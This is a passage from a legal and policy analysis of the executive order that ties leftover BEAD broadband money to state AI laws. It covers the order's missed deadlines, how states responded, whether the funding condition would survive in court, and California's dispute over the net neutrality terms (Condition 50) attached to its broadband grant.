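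The promise in section 5(b) is also much weaker than the ten-year pause in Cruz's original Senate text. It would last only as long as the grant. A company also could not enforce the order in court because, by its terms, the order creates no rights against the government. A company probably could have enforced Cruz's pause.

### Which parts spare child-safety laws

The order's exception for child safety applies to a legislative proposal, not to grants. Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws. The proposal had to leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, AI data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), and a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

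The sections on lawsuits, the list and funding have no such exception. Commerce could therefore list a state law that protects children from harmful chatbots, and the state could lose broadband money over it, even though the White House would not ask Congress to override the same law. Commerce might well leave such laws off the list, since punishing states for protecting children would be unpopular, but a legislator drafting a chatbot bill in January 2026 could not be sure of that.

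### Where the $21 billion came from

The non-deployment funds exist largely because NTIA changed the BEAD rules six months before the order. The Biden administration's 2022 rules required states to prioritize projects that ran fiber-optic cable all the way to the customer. Fiber is fast and durable but expensive in remote places. States could use cheaper technologies where the cost of fiber exceeded a limit they set, but NTIA had told them to set that limit "as high as possible." Nevada set its limit at $200,000 per location (a home or business), and its plan included 24 project areas that cost $100,000 or more per location.

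NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), issued on June 6, ended the preference for fiber. Satellite, cable and fixed wireless services could compete with fiber on equal terms if they met minimum standards for speed and delay and could be upgraded. States had to cancel their provisional awards and hold at least one more round of bidding, which NTIA called the "Benefit of the Bargain."

In that round, states had to choose the combination of projects that cost the program least. They could weigh network speed or an earlier completion date only among bids within 15% of the lowest. If a satellite company asked for $2,000 per home and both it and a fiber company qualified for priority, the state could consider fiber's advantages only if the fiber company asked for $2,300 or less. NTIA also made states drop locations that already had adequate wireless service, and reserved the right to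 reject any project it found too expensive.

By September 2026 the BEAD program was set to reach about 3.79 million locations for roughly $18.2 billion, or about $4,800 each, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). BEAD is a formula grant, so a state's share did not shrink when its building plan became cheaper, and part of the money was left over.

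NTIA and its critics largely agree that the new rules produced the leftover money. In a February blog post, NTIA (2026) called the $21 billion "savings for taxpayers." House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) said the money was left over because NTIA had forced cheaper, less reliable technology on the states. But the new rules probably don't account for all of it. NTIA had approved some states' plans for non-deployment spending under the old rules, so those states must have expected money to be left after building their networks.

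The BEAD statute lets states spend leftover money on mapping, wiring apartment buildings, connecting institutions such as libraries, and helping people get online. It also allows any other use that NTIA considers necessary for the program's goals. But the June 2025 notice withdrew every earlier approval of non-deployment spending while NTIA reviewed what to allow. This mattered for the executive order because every state now needed NTIA's permission again, and NTIA could try to attach a new condition to that permission.

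### The missed deadline and a second building round

A few days before the March 11 deadline, NTIA said it was "taking additional time" to review public comments on how states might use the BEAD money. The day before the deadline, the House Democrats warned NTIA that withholding the money over state AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful." The deadline passed without a notice. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that Commerce had not published its list of laws either.

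| Step in the order | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states (section 3) | January 10, 2026 | Created in January 2026 |
| List of onerous state AI laws (section 4) | March 11, 2026 | No sign of publication by early December |
| BEAD notice (section 5(a)) | March 11, 2026 | No sign of publication by early December |
| Review of discretionary grants (section 5(b)) | No deadline | No known grant denied or made conditional |
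| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard (section 6) | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on preemption (section 7) | March 11, 2026 | Still missing in late April |
| Proposal for Congress (section 8) | No deadline | Released in March 2026 |

Officials kept setting new dates for guidance on the leftover money. In April, Lutnick told senators to expect a plan within two months. On June 30, NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, promised a House subcommittee guidance "this summer." When Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked about the AI condition, Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that "no final decision" had been made, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She added that whatever NTIA issued would comply with the law.

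On September 3, NTIA announced a second round of construction grants for "newly identified unserved locations." These include places that new federal maps show without service and places where a company defaulted on a promise to build under another program. According to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), the notice leaves other uses to "subsequent guidance." Neither Roll Call nor Broadband Breakfast reports an AI condition on the new round.

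A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the second round was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer, and that NTIA would decide on other uses once it better understood the round's cost. The steps in the notice could take up to 277 days, into June 2027. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round might cover as many as a million locations and cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. An NTIA slide deck put the number of locations closer to 477,000. If Santorelli is right, between $11.7 billion and $15.4 billion would remain for other uses and for any AI condition.

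The order's bar applies to "non-deployment funds," so it may not cover the second round. A state with a listed law could reasonably argue that building more networks is deployment. If that is right, each location added to the round reduces the sum NTIA could use to pressure states.

Later that month, six senators asked NTIA to release guidance on other uses without waiting for the second round to finish. The group included two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Another Republican, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, wanted some of the money for precision agriculture, which uses sensors and data to manage crops. The delay held back money from every state, including those with no AI law that Trump would object to.

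NTIA's reasons for the delay explain why states had no guidance on spending but not why the list was missing, since Commerce could judge Colorado's or California's AI law without knowing what it costs to connect another 477,000 homes. Commerce did not respond to Axios' questions in April. Legal risk seems the most likely reason for the missing list. Axios noted that the agencies needed new policies that would hold up in court, and by then federal judges had struck down several of the administration's immigration conditions.

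There is little public evidence that agencies have followed the Action Plan's advice either. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which checked all 103 recommendations against public records up to August 27, describes the order's process for reviewing state laws but mentions no grant that an agency withheld. However, a low score in a grant competition would not appear in such records.

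### What states did in the meantime

States continued to pass AI laws. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report, that states were increasingly regulating how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. On December 1, 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that state AI regulation was still expanding and that interest in it was bipartisan (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

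California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier models by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws are weak evidence of defiance, some weaker than others because the states acted at different times.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after the order. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of New York's RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed that bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after Trump issued the order. Illinois is the best example of a state undeterred by the threat, because it enacted SB 315 in 2026 while still waiting to complete the agreement for its BEAD building grant.

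At the June hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán of California found it suspicious that the only two states without an approved building plan were the "two bluest states," California and Illinois. Roth denied that NTIA was holding California to a different standard. AI laws probably don't explain the delay, since NTIA had already approved New York's plan. California accepted its building grant that fall with SB 53 in force, though it disputed terms affecting other state laws, including net neutrality (Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

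Trump had singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and by July 2026 the state had repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The repeal looks at first like the order's one success.

But Colorado officials had doubts about the law before the order. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in May 2024, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start to June 2026. Levy describes a similar retreat in other states, where governors vetoed or otherwise blocked broader bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, because they thought the bills would burden the industry too much. Legislators then introduced narrower ones.

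Federal pressure may still have contributed to the repeal of Colorado's law. The state faced a possible lawsuit from the Justice Department's task force and the loss of BEAD money, but businesses had also lobbied against the law from the start. The timing of the repeal isn't enough to tell how much each of these mattered. Even after the repeal, a federal proposal that July cited the Colorado law as an example of what was wrong with state regulation.

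Axios reports that the White House called legislators in Republican states to get them to change AI bills it disliked. A Republican legislator would take a call from the president's staff seriously, whatever happened to the state's broadband money. If such a bill then failed or became narrower, party loyalty would be enough to explain it.

Better evidence would be the kind found in the drinking-age case, such as expiry clauses tied to the penalty or a rush of new laws just before the deadline. Nothing similar is apparent in spring 2026. On March 11, the day the list and the BEAD notice were due, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (2026) described dozens of states moving forward with new AI policies.

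Some legislators may nevertheless have dropped or softened a bill because they feared losing the broadband money. Such decisions are hard to detect, especially when a bill is never introduced. A poor rural state's legislature had more to fear from the order than California's did, and less reason to be the first to pass an ambitious AI law.

The order gave states little to respond to. NTIA had not told any state how it could spend its leftover BEAD money, so repealing an AI law in 2026 would not have gotten a state that money any sooner, and keeping one did not put a state behind its neighbors. Without a list, legislators also couldn't tell which laws would make a state ineligible, whereas the drinking-age law had made its condition clear. The order's failure to deter states is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a real condition on $21 billion.

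### Whether federal rules have replaced state laws

Trump presented the order as a stopgap until Congress passed a national standard. In March 2026 the White House proposed one, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Wilson Center, the White House asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws but leave states certain powers, including over child protection, zoning and their own purchasing. Axios called the four-page document more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and expected Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into a bill Democrats would also support.

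In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more detailed proposal. Their draft bill would stop states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law.

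The draft would preempt state laws directly, so states could not keep them by turning down a grant. It would also avoid some of the regulatory gap that the 2025 Senate plan risked, because a federal duty would replace the state rules on catastrophic risk. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

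Congress did not pass it before the November elections. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing by then was a fairly weak one on household electricity costs. At the end of November, federal preemption and a bill called the FRONTIER Act were still on the program for a discussion with members of Congress, alongside the California, New York and Illinois laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026)).

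As of early December 2026, no general federal AI statute had replaced the states' rules. A state that gave up its AI laws to protect its BEAD money would have had only general laws to apply to AI. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard but does not expect the election to end the differences among state laws.

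## Whether the order's funding condition would survive in court

No state appears to have sued over section 5(a) of the executive order, in which Trump told NTIA to deny leftover BEAD money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue when news of the draft broke in November 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026). But NTIA has not issued the notice that would impose the condition, so a judge would probably find a lawsuit premature. Colorado has also since repealed the law Trump objected to.

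The main arguments are fairly clear even without a notice. If a court decides what the BEAD statute allows, the states will probably win. Their bigger problem is that Congress sharply limited the courts' power to review NTIA's decisions in this program.

### What the BEAD statute lets NTIA decide

In the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, Congress dealt separately with how much money each state gets and how the state may spend it. Subsection (c) sets the amounts, which do not depend on a state's laws. Every state gets at least $100 million. NTIA divides 10% of the total according to each state's share of the unserved homes and businesses in areas where building is expensive, and the rest according to its share of all unserved locations.

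To receive its money under subsection (e), a state submits an initial proposal and then a final one. NTIA must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the Act and falls within the permitted uses in subsection (f). If NTIA approves the final proposal, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, cites subsections (e) and (f) as the basis for the condition. The government would probably argue that AI services give people a reason to want fast internet, so state laws that hinder AI make BEAD networks less valuable. NTIA could then conclude that giving such a state more money is not in the public interest.

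Sean Conway, a former general counsel of NTIA, gave this position some support in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025), saying that the statute leaves the agency's head a lot of leeway and that a challenge on this ground could be difficult. Officials in both administrations have used that leeway to set and rewrite the program's rules, but those rules concerned the networks that BEAD would pay for. The AI condition is a crossover condition, and nobody had tried one in this program before.

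Brian McGrail makes the most detailed case for the states in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (2026). He advised the deputy secretary of commerce under Biden and now works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he is not a neutral observer. He mainly argues that NTIA must judge the spending a state proposes, not the state's other policies.

Suppose Illinois, which has a law on frontier models, and a neighboring state with no AI laws both want to buy laptops for poor households. Subsection (f) expressly permits programs that provide affordable devices. The laptops would do equal good in both states, yet NTIA would have to find that only the neighbor's purchase served the public interest. That finding is hard to justify under a test about how funds are used.

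The "purposes of this Act" don't help the government much either. According to a note in the Code, "this Act" means Division F of the 2021 infrastructure law, which deals with broadband. Congress created BEAD "to bridge the digital divide," and AI appears nowhere in the section.

The last item in subsection (f) permits "any use determined necessary by the Assistant Secretary," who heads NTIA, to advance the program's goals. This gives NTIA discretion, but only over uses that Congress did not list. NTIA could refuse to let a state spend BEAD money on an AI training center, but it would need some other reason to refuse a listed use such as the laptops.

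NTIA may also issue guidance "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the program. The housing department had more direct power over grant terms in *County of King v. Turner* but still lost. That decision doesn't bind the court in Washington, D.C., that would hear a BEAD case, and the government could use Judge Bumatay's dissent to argue for deferring to the agency.

### What must happen to unused money

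If a state does not use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA "shall reallocate" the unused amount among states with approved final proposals, again by formula. McGrail argues that this duty would mean little if NTIA could cut off a state whenever it disliked the state's laws. NTIA might reply that an ineligible state has failed to use its money, but a state hasn't failed to use money that NTIA forbade it to spend.

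Congress also tried to keep money available to a state's residents when the state government failed to secure it. If a state misses a deadline for a proposal or cannot get one approved, its cities and counties may apply in its place. NTIA can offer the money to other states only if the local applications fail too. It would be odd for Congress to protect residents from their state's failed application but let NTIA penalize them for its AI policy.

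The power to deobligate money is also limited. Subsection (g) lists poor performance, wasteful or fraudulent spending, and breaches of the rules on distributing funds to internet providers, none of which covers enforcing an AI law. The list isn't exhaustive, because the subsection also preserves NTIA's "other authority under applicable law," but NTIA would have to identify that authority.

The states may have a simpler argument, because approval of a state's final proposal triggers the duty to release the rest of its allocation. NTIA announced in late August 2026 that it had approved every final proposal, Roll Call reports, although California's and Illinois's still needed clearance from another Commerce Department agency. NTIA could answer that it approved only the construction plans and has yet to approve any use for the leftover money. But the statute allows each state only one final proposal,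 so NTIA has no obvious second occasion to apply the public interest test. It can accept corrections to a proposal, and it would probably have to treat a later spending plan as a correction.

This argument would work against any long delay in releasing the money, whatever the reason. House Democrats were already arguing in November 2025 that withholding non-deployment funds would violate the BEAD law (Cole, 2025, *NTIA Can't Block BEAD's Nondeployment Funds, Dems Say*).

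### The major questions doctrine

If a judge found the statute ambiguous, the states could invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over a matter of "vast economic and political significance" to show that Congress clearly authorized it. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal.

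McGrail thinks the doctrine fits section 5(a), because the administration would be using $21 billion and a phrase like "public interest" to influence national AI policy. The history in Congress also helps the states. In *West Virginia*, the Court gave weight to Congress's repeated refusal to enact a program like the agency's. The Senate removed a similar AI condition from the budget bill five months before Trump signed the order.

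The government could reply that the doctrine restrains agencies that regulate people, and that a grant is different because a state can turn it down. McGrail concedes that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulation. But in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court used it to block the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt, and rejected the argument that government benefits are exempt. The government would therefore need a narrower distinction than the one between benefits and regulation.

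A better reply would rely on *Biden v. Missouri*, the hospital vaccination case, because that condition affected millions of workers and the statute did not mention vaccines. But the health secretary had long set health standards for those hospitals, while NTIA has no comparable history with AI.

A related rule requires Congress to be "unmistakably clear" when it displaces traditional state powers, such as consumer protection. This somewhat strengthens the states' case, though the government would again argue that a funding condition doesn't displace any powers of a state that declines the money.

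### Notice and relatedness

The constitutional limits from *Dole* overlap with the dispute over the statute. The government should have little difficulty meeting two of the requirements. Judges defer heavily on what serves the general welfare, and promoting AI qualifies easily. The condition also wouldn't require states to violate anyone's constitutional rights, since no one has a constitutional right to have a state enforce its AI disclosure law.

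The clear-notice rule is much harder for the government to satisfy, because it depends on what a state could learn from the statute, and a governor reading the BEAD law in 2021 would have found nothing about AI. States would learn of the condition from the agencies instead. NTIA would presumably announce it before states decided whether to take the leftover money, and Commerce's list would identify the offending laws by name.

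Even under the Eleventh Circuit's fairly lenient approach in the tax-cut cases, Congress must have provided some condition for the agency to fill in. The tax provision at least mentioned taxes, while NTIA would have to rely on the general requirement that it approve a state's plans. That requirement did give states notice that they might not get everything they asked for.

To meet the relatedness requirement, the government would have to show that state AI laws reduce demand for broadband enough to matter to a program that builds networks. Conway called this link the "most interesting legal question" about the condition. The first part of the argument is reasonable, since many AI services need a good connection.

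The rest of the argument is weak. A law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan doesn't stop anyone in rural Illinois from using a chatbot. Even if a law made some AI products worse or more expensive, most households would still want broadband for work, school and video. And a developer that changes its model to comply with California law will often sell the changed model in every state, so the effect on demand would extend beyond the state that lost the funding.

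McGrail gives the example of cryptocurrency. Blockchain applications also use the internet, so under this theory NTIA could withhold money from states with strict cryptocurrency rules. It could presumably do the same over rules on online gambling or streaming services. The BEAD statute doesn't specify how important an application must be, though a defender might distinguish AI in practice by saying that it is more important than cryptocurrency and uses more data.

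The condition might also work against its stated purpose, because it would block spending on things like laptops, which increase demand for broadband far more directly than repealing an AI law does. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute, a broadband policy group, pointed out that the administration had made it easier for projects without fiber to win BEAD grants, yet was now claiming that the program should promote AI, which benefits from fast networks.

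*Dole* helps the government somewhat, because Rehnquist accepted a loose connection between beer sales and highway construction. But he was deferring to Congress, whereas NTIA would be writing its justification on the president's instructions.

The government's argument would be stronger for some projects. According to Fierce Network, Governor Jeff Landry of Louisiana proposed spending leftover money on AI infrastructure and training for AI jobs. If a state requested money for a project like that while its own laws prevented the project from operating, NTIA would have a good reason to refuse, but that reason wouldn't justify refusing the same state's request for laptops.

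### Coercion

West Virginia is a useful test because its leftover money is large compared with its budget. McGrail estimates it at about 2.8% of the state's $20.4 billion budget, or roughly $570 million. The comparable share was under half of one percent in *Dole* and over 10% in *NFIB*. For West Virginia, a share over 10% would be more than $2 billion.

As a share of the state's budget, West Virginia's potential loss is therefore more than five times the loss in *Dole* and less than a third of the loss in *NFIB*. Even that share overstates the pressure, because the BEAD money would arrive once, while Medicaid money arrives every year. If West Virginia spent the BEAD money over four years, it would amount to about 0.7% of the state's budget each year. Other states risk less. McGrail puts the highest losses at 2% to 3% of annual spending.

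The states could make a stronger argument about the condition's timing, since they had already planned how to use the money. Colorado intended to spend about $406 million on purposes other than networks, such as training broadband workers, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule*. A new demand on an unrelated subject looks like the surprise that troubled Chief Justice Roberts in *NFIB*. Bullock (2025) calls the plan "arguably" coercive in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, while McGrail thinks coercion is probably not a problem for the government. McGrail is more likely to be right, because no appeals court has found coercion when so little of a state's budget was at risk.

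That could change if agencies also used section 5(b), which covers discretionary grants. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that these make up more than a quarter of federal grants to states and localities. A state that stood to lose its BEAD money and many of its discretionary grants at once would have a much better claim.

### Whether a court could hear the case

Congress gave NTIA's BEAD decisions unusual protection from lawsuits. Subsection (o) exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which judges normally use to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Judge McConnell relied partly on that act when he struck down the immigration condition on transportation grants.

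Subsection (n) sends every challenge to a decision "made under this section" to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., so states could not sue in Rhode Island, where they have won several of the immigration cases. The Washington court must uphold NTIA's decision unless it finds corruption, fraud, actual bias, a refusal to review the record, or "other misbehavior" that harmed someone's rights.

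Most of these grounds closely follow the Federal Arbitration Act, which lets courts overturn a private arbitrator's award only in extreme cases. That act also lets courts overturn an award when the arbitrators "exceeded their powers," but Congress left this ground out of the BEAD statute. The government can argue that the omission was deliberate and that a court must uphold even a decision NTIA had no authority to make.

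The states' most direct answer is that a decision beyond NTIA's powers isn't "made under this section", so subsection (n) doesn't apply. Courts sometimes accept such claims, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition, and where no other adequate route to review exists. The duties to release and reallocate BEAD money are specific, but Congress wrote no express ban on conditions about AI. States would also have to show that a right to sue only over fraud and similar misconduct isn't an adequate alternative.

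Constitutional claims have a better chance of surviving subsection (n), because judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress barred courts from hearing them. The states can't just relabel their statutory claim as constitutional, since the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. But they could rely on the clear-notice rule, a constitutional limit that requires a judge to ask whether Congress put the condition in the statute. The states might therefore get an answer to their best statutory question through a constitutional claim.

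States could also challenge Commerce's list of onerous laws. Subsections (n) and (o) protect decisions that NTIA's head makes under the BEAD statute, but the order assigns the list to the secretary of commerce under a different law. The Administrative Procedure Act would probably apply to the list. However, the government would argue that the list alone harms nobody, and a judge might make the states wait until NTIA used the list to deny them money.

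A lawsuit over another broadband program suggests how a challenge might go. After Trump ended funding under the Digital Equity Act, the National Digital Inclusion Alliance sued over competitive grants that NTIA helps to run (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The government argued that the case was in the wrong court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants Court to Toss Suit Trying to Protect Digital Equity Act* (2026). The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group on the plaintiff's side, says that in July the court let the case proceed and the government conceded that it would reinstate the program. The government would find it even harder to argue that a state's BEAD case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, because Congress named the district court in the statute.

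NTIA may also have to send an AI notice to Congress before it can take effect. In December 2025 GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the agency's June restructuring notice was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and should have been sent to Congress. Cooley, a law firm, thinks an AI notice could also count as a rule. Subsection (o) contains no exemption from the act. But courts generally don't enforce the act, and Trump could veto a resolution of disapproval, so the requirement is more likely to delay the condition than to defeat it.

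Blair Levin, a policy adviser at New Street Research, gave the states a "material chance" of winning, although he thought the statute made NTIA's decisions difficult to challenge. Bullock thought they had "at least a decent chance." States have done well in challenges to other funding conditions. Casey (2026), in *More than 24 states sue Trump administration after it put conditions on*, an Associated Press report on disaster grants, writes that courts have repeatedly found the administration's approach unlawful. But most of those grants lacked BEAD's protections against review.

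A state might comply even if it expected to win in court. Levin and Conway both thought some states would rather have the money early than fight over it for years. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, told Vermont legislators that NTIA's authority to hold back the funds was unclear, and asked, "Does it matter?" A legislature that is unsure about an AI bill may drop it to avoid finding out whether NTIA can withhold the money.

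### If Congress enacted the condition

Most of the states' best arguments depend on the executive branch having written the condition. The table compares section 5(a) with the condition Senator Cruz proposed in 2025.

| Objection | NTIA imposes the condition under the order | Congress enacts the 2025 Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Congress gave no authority | Strong | Disappears |
| Major questions doctrine | Fairly strong | Disappears |
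| Clear notice | Strong, because the statute does not mention AI | Weaker, and limited to unclear terms |
| Relatedness | Fairly strong | Weak for new money, stronger for existing grants |
| Coercion | Weak | Very weak for new money, somewhat stronger for existing grants |

Clear notice would still have been an issue, because parts of the Senate text were confusing. A state would have known that it had to stop enforcing AI laws, but it might not have known whether its robocall law counted as one, or whether a burden on AI was "undue or disproportionate." Cruz and Senator Cantwell disagreed about which money was at risk, so a state could plausibly have said that it did not know what it was accepting. A court might then have enforced the condition only against the new money.

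Cruz's plan tied its condition more closely to the purpose of the funding than the order did, but only for the new money, which states could have spent on AI infrastructure. The plan had no such advantage for existing grants, though judges would probably still have given Congress's reasons for the condition more weight than NTIA's.

A state also could not easily have called an offer of new money coercive, because declining it would have left the state no worse off, at least on Cruz's reading. A state that accepted a few million dollars and then lost its whole BEAD grant would have had a better argument, but the government could have replied that the state took that risk voluntarily.

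Congress could also go further than Cruz did and apply the order's condition directly to the $21 billion. Each state would still risk a far smaller share of its budget than in *NFIB*. States would mainly argue that Congress had changed the terms after they joined the program. That argument has some merit for money NTIA has already obligated, though the drinking-age condition also applied to existing aid.

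Subsection (n) would also have helped the government under Cruz's plan. The plan would have amended the same section of the BEAD statute, so the limits on review would apparently have covered NTIA's decisions about which states had broken the pause. A state that believed its law was exempt could have lost its grant, and a court could have overturned the decision only for fraud, bias or similar misconduct.

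## California's broadband grant and its net neutrality law

NTIA has not imposed the AI condition, but it has already used BEAD grants to restrict enforcement of another kind of state technology law. In November 2025, a month before Trump signed the AI order, the agency told states they could not enforce net neutrality or broadband price rules against companies building networks with BEAD grants. California accepted its $1.42 billion construction grant a year later while disputing that restriction.

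Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow the sites and apps its customers choose, or charge those sites for faster delivery. California passed a net neutrality law in 2018, after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed the federal rules. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to restore the federal rules, so a provider exempt from state law faces no net neutrality rule.

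AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data caps as soon as California could enforce its net neutrality law, according to Barbara van Schewick's *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026). Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who supports the law, argues that it works mainly through the threat of enforcement, which NTIA wants states to give up.

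### What Condition 50 requires

The demand is the fiftieth term in NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) for BEAD grants, so both sides call it Condition 50. It bars a state from enforcing any rule that "directly or indirectly" regulates the rates, terms and conditions of broadband service, as well as net neutrality rules, open access rules (which make a company share its network with competitors) and "other utility-style rules."

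Condition 50 protects the internet providers that receive BEAD money through the state, along with their affiliates. It covers everything they do in the state, including service to homes that BEAD did not pay to connect.

Some press accounts describe the condition as broader than it is. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, writes that participating states must stop enforcing net neutrality rules, but a state could still enforce them against a company with no BEAD grant. This distinction matters less in California because, by van Schewick's count, about 69% of the money goes to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX. The condition would shield three of the four major home internet providers and two of the three major wireless carriers, while small providers that received no grant would still have to follow the rules.

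Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, describes the condition as covering all state broadband laws, including future ones. The condition does cover future laws, since the text has no cutoff date, but "all" goes too far. A 2019 California law that bans slowing first responders' connections during emergencies clearly falls within the condition, which lists throttling among its examples. California passed that law after Verizon slowed the connection of firefighters fighting a huge wildfire. State rules on keeping people connected during disasters are a harder case, because NTIA could argue that they indirectly regulate the terms of service, and California could answer that they are safety rules.

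Dayen and van Schewick both say that California would give up enforcement for 14 years. That is a reasonable estimate, but the figure doesn't appear in Condition 50. The condition lasts as long as a company has any BEAD subgrant in its construction phase or its "federal interest period," which for a network project ends ten years after the year in which the state closes out the subgrant. If the last project closes out in 2030, the promise expires on December 31, 2040, about 14 years after California accepted the money. The actual date depends on when a company's last project closes out, and the promise covers the company's whole business in the state until then.

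### NTIA's reasons for the condition

Congress let NTIA issue guidance to ensure that BEAD projects proceed in a "timely and effective manner." NTIA reasons that price rules and net neutrality laws raise costs and discourage investment, making it harder for companies to finish expensive rural networks. It cites, among other research, a study of OECD countries that found a strong negative effect on fiber investment. NTIA extends the condition to the whole state because extra costs in one place could lead a company to default on its BEAD projects elsewhere.

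This argument is more convincing for a small rural provider than for Comcast or AT&T, which are unlikely to abandon a subsidized project because of a net neutrality law. A study of investment across countries is also weak evidence of whether companies will default on networks they have agreed to build. California's law was seven years old when companies competed for BEAD money there, though some may have expected the federal government to free them from it.

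NTIA also points out that Congress did not authorize it to regulate broadband prices, and concludes that letting states do so would contradict Congress's intent. This is its weakest argument, because a limit on a federal agency's power does not restrict the states. California could use the same provision against NTIA by arguing that an agency with no power over prices should not use grants to decide who may regulate them.

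### A dropped bill and the appeals to refuse the grant

NTIA had influenced California policy even before it wrote Condition 50. In 2025 Assemblymember Tasha Boerner introduced a bill requiring internet providers to offer low-income households a $15 monthly plan. Engadget's *Trump tells states they'll lose out on broadband fund* reports that she withdrew it after NTIA said California could lose up to $1.86 billion in BEAD funds. At a later hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Boerner said she had made the "difficult decision to hold that bill" because of the administration's new policies.

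The link between federal policy and a state's decision is more direct here than in any of the AI cases, because Boerner named the federal policy as her reason, while Colorado's legislature had several reasons to repeal its AI law. NTIA got this result with only a warning, before any state had signed a promise not to enforce such laws.

NTIA approved California's building plan in July 2026. Fierce Network (2026) reports that it covers 270,571 homes and businesses, down from the 338,564 the state had proposed in December. The award followed on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until November 1 to accept it. In mid-September the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which runs the program for the state, cleared the way for him to accept the award, according to CalMatters' *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband* (2026).

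Van Schewick urged Newsom to challenge Condition 50 in court before accepting the grant. On October 21, the consumer group The Utility Reform Network and its allies said California should refuse the money unless NTIA removed the condition (Keith 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*).

Public Knowledge, a group that supports net neutrality, estimated that accepting could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. Johnson reports the total without the calculation behind it. When Verizon bought Frontier, the CPUC required the merged company to offer a $20 plan, which van Schewick says could save each eligible household up to $30 a month. At that rate, about 3.2 million households, more than half of the 5.8 million that qualify, would have to save the full amount every month for 14 years to reach $16 billion.

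A report on Boerner's bill gives a lower figure. According to Broadband Breakfast, it found that a $15 plan would save nearly $100 million a year for more than 500,000 low-income households that already had basic service. Over 14 years, that is about $1.4 billion, roughly the size of the grant. The $16 billion figure therefore looks like an upper limit that depends on very high enrollment, but even a much smaller loss could outweigh the grant if California would otherwise have enforced strong price rules.

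### Taking the money under protest

In a letter of November 2, the CPUC accepted the grant anyway but reserved the right to challenge its terms. According to the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the commission argued in the letter that it could not waive duties that state law imposes on it or bind other California officials who enforce the law. NTIA replied that the award terms "constitute the entire agreement" between the two agencies.

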